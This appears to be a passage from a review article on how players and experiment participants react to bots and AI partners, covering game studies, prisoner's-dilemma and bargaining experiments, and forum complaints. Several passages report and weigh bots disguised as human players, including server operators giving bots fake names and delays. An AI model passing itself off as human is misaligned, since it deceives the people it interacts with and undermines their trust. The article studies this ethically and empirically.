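Hudson and Cairns also asked players of *King Arthur's Gold*, a game in which teams build castles and attack each other, to imagine a server where they could not tell bots from people. Most expected to feel less immersed and much less connected to the other players. One disagreed, pointing out that someone who joins to repair a building during a battle may not care who is fighting outside.

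Hudson and Cairns compared such opinions with actual play by having eight experienced shooter players try *Unreal Tournament* in two groups of four. Four bots, with names that did not give them away, joined each group. The players knew that the match included bots but not which characters were bots.

In the first match, a team deathmatch, each side tried to kill more opponents than the other. The players were too busy to think about who was human and said that it did not matter. Teammates were just "people to not shoot". They then played capture the flag, where a team has to steal the enemy's flag and defend its own. This time they wanted to know who the humans were, because people were more dangerous opponents and more useful teammates. They played more cautiously, discussed tactics and asked "who was that?" when somebody killed them.

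The second group became so interested in finding the humans that they cared less about winning. Once players thought they knew who was human, they mostly ignored the enemy bots unless one took the flag.

The same eight people then played *Puji*, in which two players each secretly control one of many identical monks. Each tries to find and kick the other while moving like the computer-controlled monks. Players said they felt intensely hunted, which they attributed entirely to the other person. They also knew each other and shared a screen and keyboard, which may have added to the tension.

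Eight people are too few to show how common these reactions are. Still, the same players reacted differently to equally skilled bots in two modes of the same game, and they cared who was human when it affected what they should do. This suggests that people's opinions about bots in general are a poor guide to how they will react in a particular mode.

### Honesty and cooperation

People's beliefs about a partner can also change how they treat that partner. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating earn much more than two who keep defecting.

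In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either another person or a learning program called S++. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so some people played with a bot they believed was human, and others with a human they believed was a bot.

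People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% of rounds with other people. The program rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection, which kept cooperation steady while it declined between humans. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed was a bot, and disclosing that the program was one lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The disclosed bot therefore received less cooperation than a person did for much of the game, and caught up only because cooperation between people kept falling.

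There was no clear difference in cooperation in the first round, but from the second round on, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whatever it had done before. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude from such results that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to return cooperation. People may be willing to try cooperating with a bot but feel less bound to continue.

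Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 participants that people did better if they treated the bot as if it were human, but this made no noticeable difference.

The result creates a conflict between honesty and efficiency. People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so distrust of a bot that disclosed its identity also reduced its human partner's earnings. Yet a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people would have to agree on a policy in advance. They compare this with orchestra auditions behind a screen, though they consider disguised bots ethically harder to justify.

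In an audition, however, everyone knows the screen is there. The equivalent in a game would be to announce that some players are bots without saying which ones. The experiment did not test this, because every participant was told that their partner was definitely a human or definitely a bot.

Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who favoured a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that contact with another person can have hard-to-measure benefits that developers may overlook when they pursue efficiency.

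### Follow-ups with language models

The same bias appears with newer systems. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three supposed opponents: a human, a language model and a program with fixed rules. All three were really the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the "human" and about 48% of the time with each of the others. They also took 14% longer to decide when playing the "human" than when playing the "language model", which suggests they thought harder about a person's intentions.

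The difference in cooperation came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human and 42% with the supposed fixed program. Women cooperated about 53% of the time with the supposed fixed program, more than with the language model. The sample was small, so the difference between men and women needs confirmation.

A much larger experiment measured the effects of doubt as well as belief. For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games in pairs. Sometimes ChatGPT made one player's decision, but that player still received the winnings. The table shows how people treated a partner when they knew whether the partner or ChatGPT had made the decision.

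| Decision | Human partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a game where joint cooperation pays best | 76% | 70% |
| Chooses the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People were less generous when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, although a real person still gained or lost by their choices. This difference disappeared when they did not know whether their partner had left the decision to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of their effect on payoffs. The index was 0.69 when people knew a human was deciding, 0.65 when they knew it was ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they did not know.

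Although people expected many unknown partners to use ChatGPT, they treated them as well as they treated partners they knew were human. Players in the uncertain condition left 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT. If people had averaged their treatment of humans and AI in that proportion, the index would have been about 0.67.

This suggests that a company might avoid much of the conflict by announcing that bots are present without labelling each one. However, these games were brief and gave players almost no reason to be suspicious. A person also always received the money, which is not true with a company bot. A player who has watched a strange opponent for ten minutes might be much less generous.

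Conversation may remove the problem in another way. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which most of the 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemma games with GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round.

Pairs of people who chatted before every round cooperated about eight points less than people did with the AI, though the difference was only marginally significant and was unclear in the last three games. The most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move when playing with a human and to cooperate every time when playing with the AI. The AI usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people had little reason to punish it.

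Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of the usual bias against machines once people could talk. But the AI behaved differently from the human partners, and nobody played with an AI that pretended to be human. The experiment shows that an AI can do at least as well as a person when players know it is an AI, but they might have cooperated even more if they had believed it was human.

Identity may also matter less in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a simple program play a game where each player could contribute up to 100 tokens per round to a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally. They told some groups that the program was human and others that it was AI. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and a further test ruled out an average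 difference of more than five tokens.

The participants saw only their group's total contribution, so they could not tell who had been generous or selfish. Mutzner and colleagues think this may explain why the label had no effect. Nearly a fifth of the participants later said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding their data did not change the result. A player in a large battle who sees only which side is winning may likewise have little reason to care which teammates are bots.

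### What a false label costs a person

The same bias can hurt people who are taken for bots. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but the game labeled some of them as AI. Players could see their opponents' labels but not their own.

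In groups that included both players labelled Human and players labelled AI, those labelled AI earned about 18% less per round, an average of £0.73 instead of £0.88. The other players left them out of deals somewhat more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. When players labelled Human had one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the opponent labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

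The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with one player labelled as AI as in groups with two. It also showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds, so playing as people do for that long was evidently not enough to remove the disadvantage of the label.

A player whom others privately suspect of being a bot is in a similar position. They get fewer invitations or worse offers and may never learn why. But the 18% is not an estimate of what such a player would lose in an MMO, because the experiment gave players a definite label, whereas suspicion is often mild. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that people treat a partner who might be an AI better than one they know is an AI.

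If players treat suspected bots worse, much of the harm will fall on human players. In the earlier example where one opponent in ten is a bot, about 80% of accusations are against humans.

### Who gets accused, and how they can answer

People who play very long hours, write carefully or are new to a game seem especially likely to be falsely accused. The earlier examples suggest that judges and detection software can mistake them for bots, but do not show how often MMO players accuse each group.

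Players who suspect that someone is an AI may test them without their agreement. Some of the *King Arthur's Gold* players said they would block a suspect's path or act strangely and watch the reaction. If the suspect is a person, this spoils part of their game. A question in chat is less disruptive, but somebody who has turned chat off or does not understand the language will appear to fail.

Competent play is also poor proof of being human. In the *Unreal Tournament* deathmatch, players said they could recognize another human only by a clear mistake, such as shooting a teammate, which the bots never did. Careful players therefore gave the others less evidence that they were human. A credential would not prove that a human is playing either, because it cannot show who is choosing the moves.

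Forum posts give some idea of how repeated deception affects a community. Hudson and Cairns collected about 8,000 words of discussion, mainly about *Unreal Tournament* and *Team Fortress 2*. Some server operators gave bots human-looking names and false connection delays to make their servers seem busy. Players who discovered this felt "cheated" or "tricked". Many accepted bots if they were clearly labelled.

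Hudson and Cairns write that disguised bots reduced trust and drove many players away. Posts found by searching for phrases such as "fake bots" are anecdotal evidence for this, because such searches mostly find people with a complaint. In the *King Arthur's Gold* survey, some players said they would probably assume everybody was a bot if they could not tell. These remarks make it plausible that players would withdraw to friends and private groups, where they already know who is human, but do not show how many players do so.

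*PUBG* players may have spent more time with friends after meeting bots, but the increase is uncertain and could reflect greater confidence rather than such a withdrawal. The owner of the private *World of Warcraft* server made the opposite choice and filled it with 1,800 bots for company.

### Whether the difference matters

Some players care mainly about whether the game is good. *The Participation Game* (2023) describes a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which MMO players preferred an AI teammate to an unknown human if the AI could help them win. This suggests that a useful bot can replace a stranger in a team, but the comparison didn't cover friends. The *Unreal Tournament* deathmatch and the popularity of *PUBG*'s unlabelled bots also suggest that many players can enjoy a casual match without knowing who is human.

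The opposing view is that competition, friendship and recognition depend on another person. The experiments on enjoyment only partly support this, because they show that people enjoy a game more when they *believe* their opponent is human, even if it is a computer. Players could therefore enjoy playing an undetected bot as much as a person, and might enjoy playing a person less if they thought it was a bot. These results are at least as strong an argument against telling players that they face bots as against using bots.

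The players who complained on forums were angry because what they had believed about their opponents was false, which enjoyment scores do not measure. Some of them had no objection to playing with bots. Someone who beats a rival wants the rival to have been real, not only to have seemed real during the match. In Skillz's survey, 66.8% of one group said they would leave a cash game over hidden bots, and they had the further reason that money was at stake.

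Evidence about recognition is weaker. *Puji* players felt that another mind was trying to find them, but they were eight acquaintances who knew who their opponent was. Friendship is even harder to study this way. Hudson and Cairns point out that people form friendships and fall in love in MMOs, but most of these experiments involved strangers who met for minutes. A questionnaire after five minutes of *Tetris* cannot show what it would mean to a player to learn that a guild companion of three years was a program.

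When other characters serve mainly as targets, obstacles or temporary help, the evidence therefore supports players who say that the difference does not matter. Players who say that it does matter have good evidence that many players want to know, but weaker evidence that they would notice a convincing substitute. Measuring enjoyment cannot settle whether an undiscovered deception wrongs a player who had a good time, because that is an ethical question.

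### Beyond games

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues warn that their result concerns one kind of disclosure and one kind of cooperation. They think a similar loss could occur at a help desk, where customers might wait for a person when a bot could solve the problem sooner. But knowing that a partner is a machine could make other conversations easier. People may, for instance, find it less awkward to give a bot negative feedback about a product.

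The task probably matters as much outside games as it did in *Unreal Tournament*. Anwar and Georgalos cite an analysis of 163 studies, mostly outside games, which found that people prefer AI to a human only when they consider the AI more capable and see no need for personal treatment. A bot that fills an empty place in a casual match may meet both conditions, but one that acts as a companion would be less likely to meet the second.

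Laboratory games may also understate how strongly people react in real online games. Hudson and Cairns argue that many people join public servers to meet others, unlike participants in an experiment, so they expect disappointment to be greater on those servers. Their support for this comes from the forum posts, however.

The bargaining experiment has a more direct parallel in people's increasing use of AI to act for them. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the players labelled AI were negotiating on behalf of humans, and these players still earned less. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate may therefore get a worse deal even if the AI bargains well. That gives people an incentive to hide their use of AI, and some already respond to it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players left 41% of decisions to ChatGPT when their partner could not tell, compared with 38% when the partner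 could.
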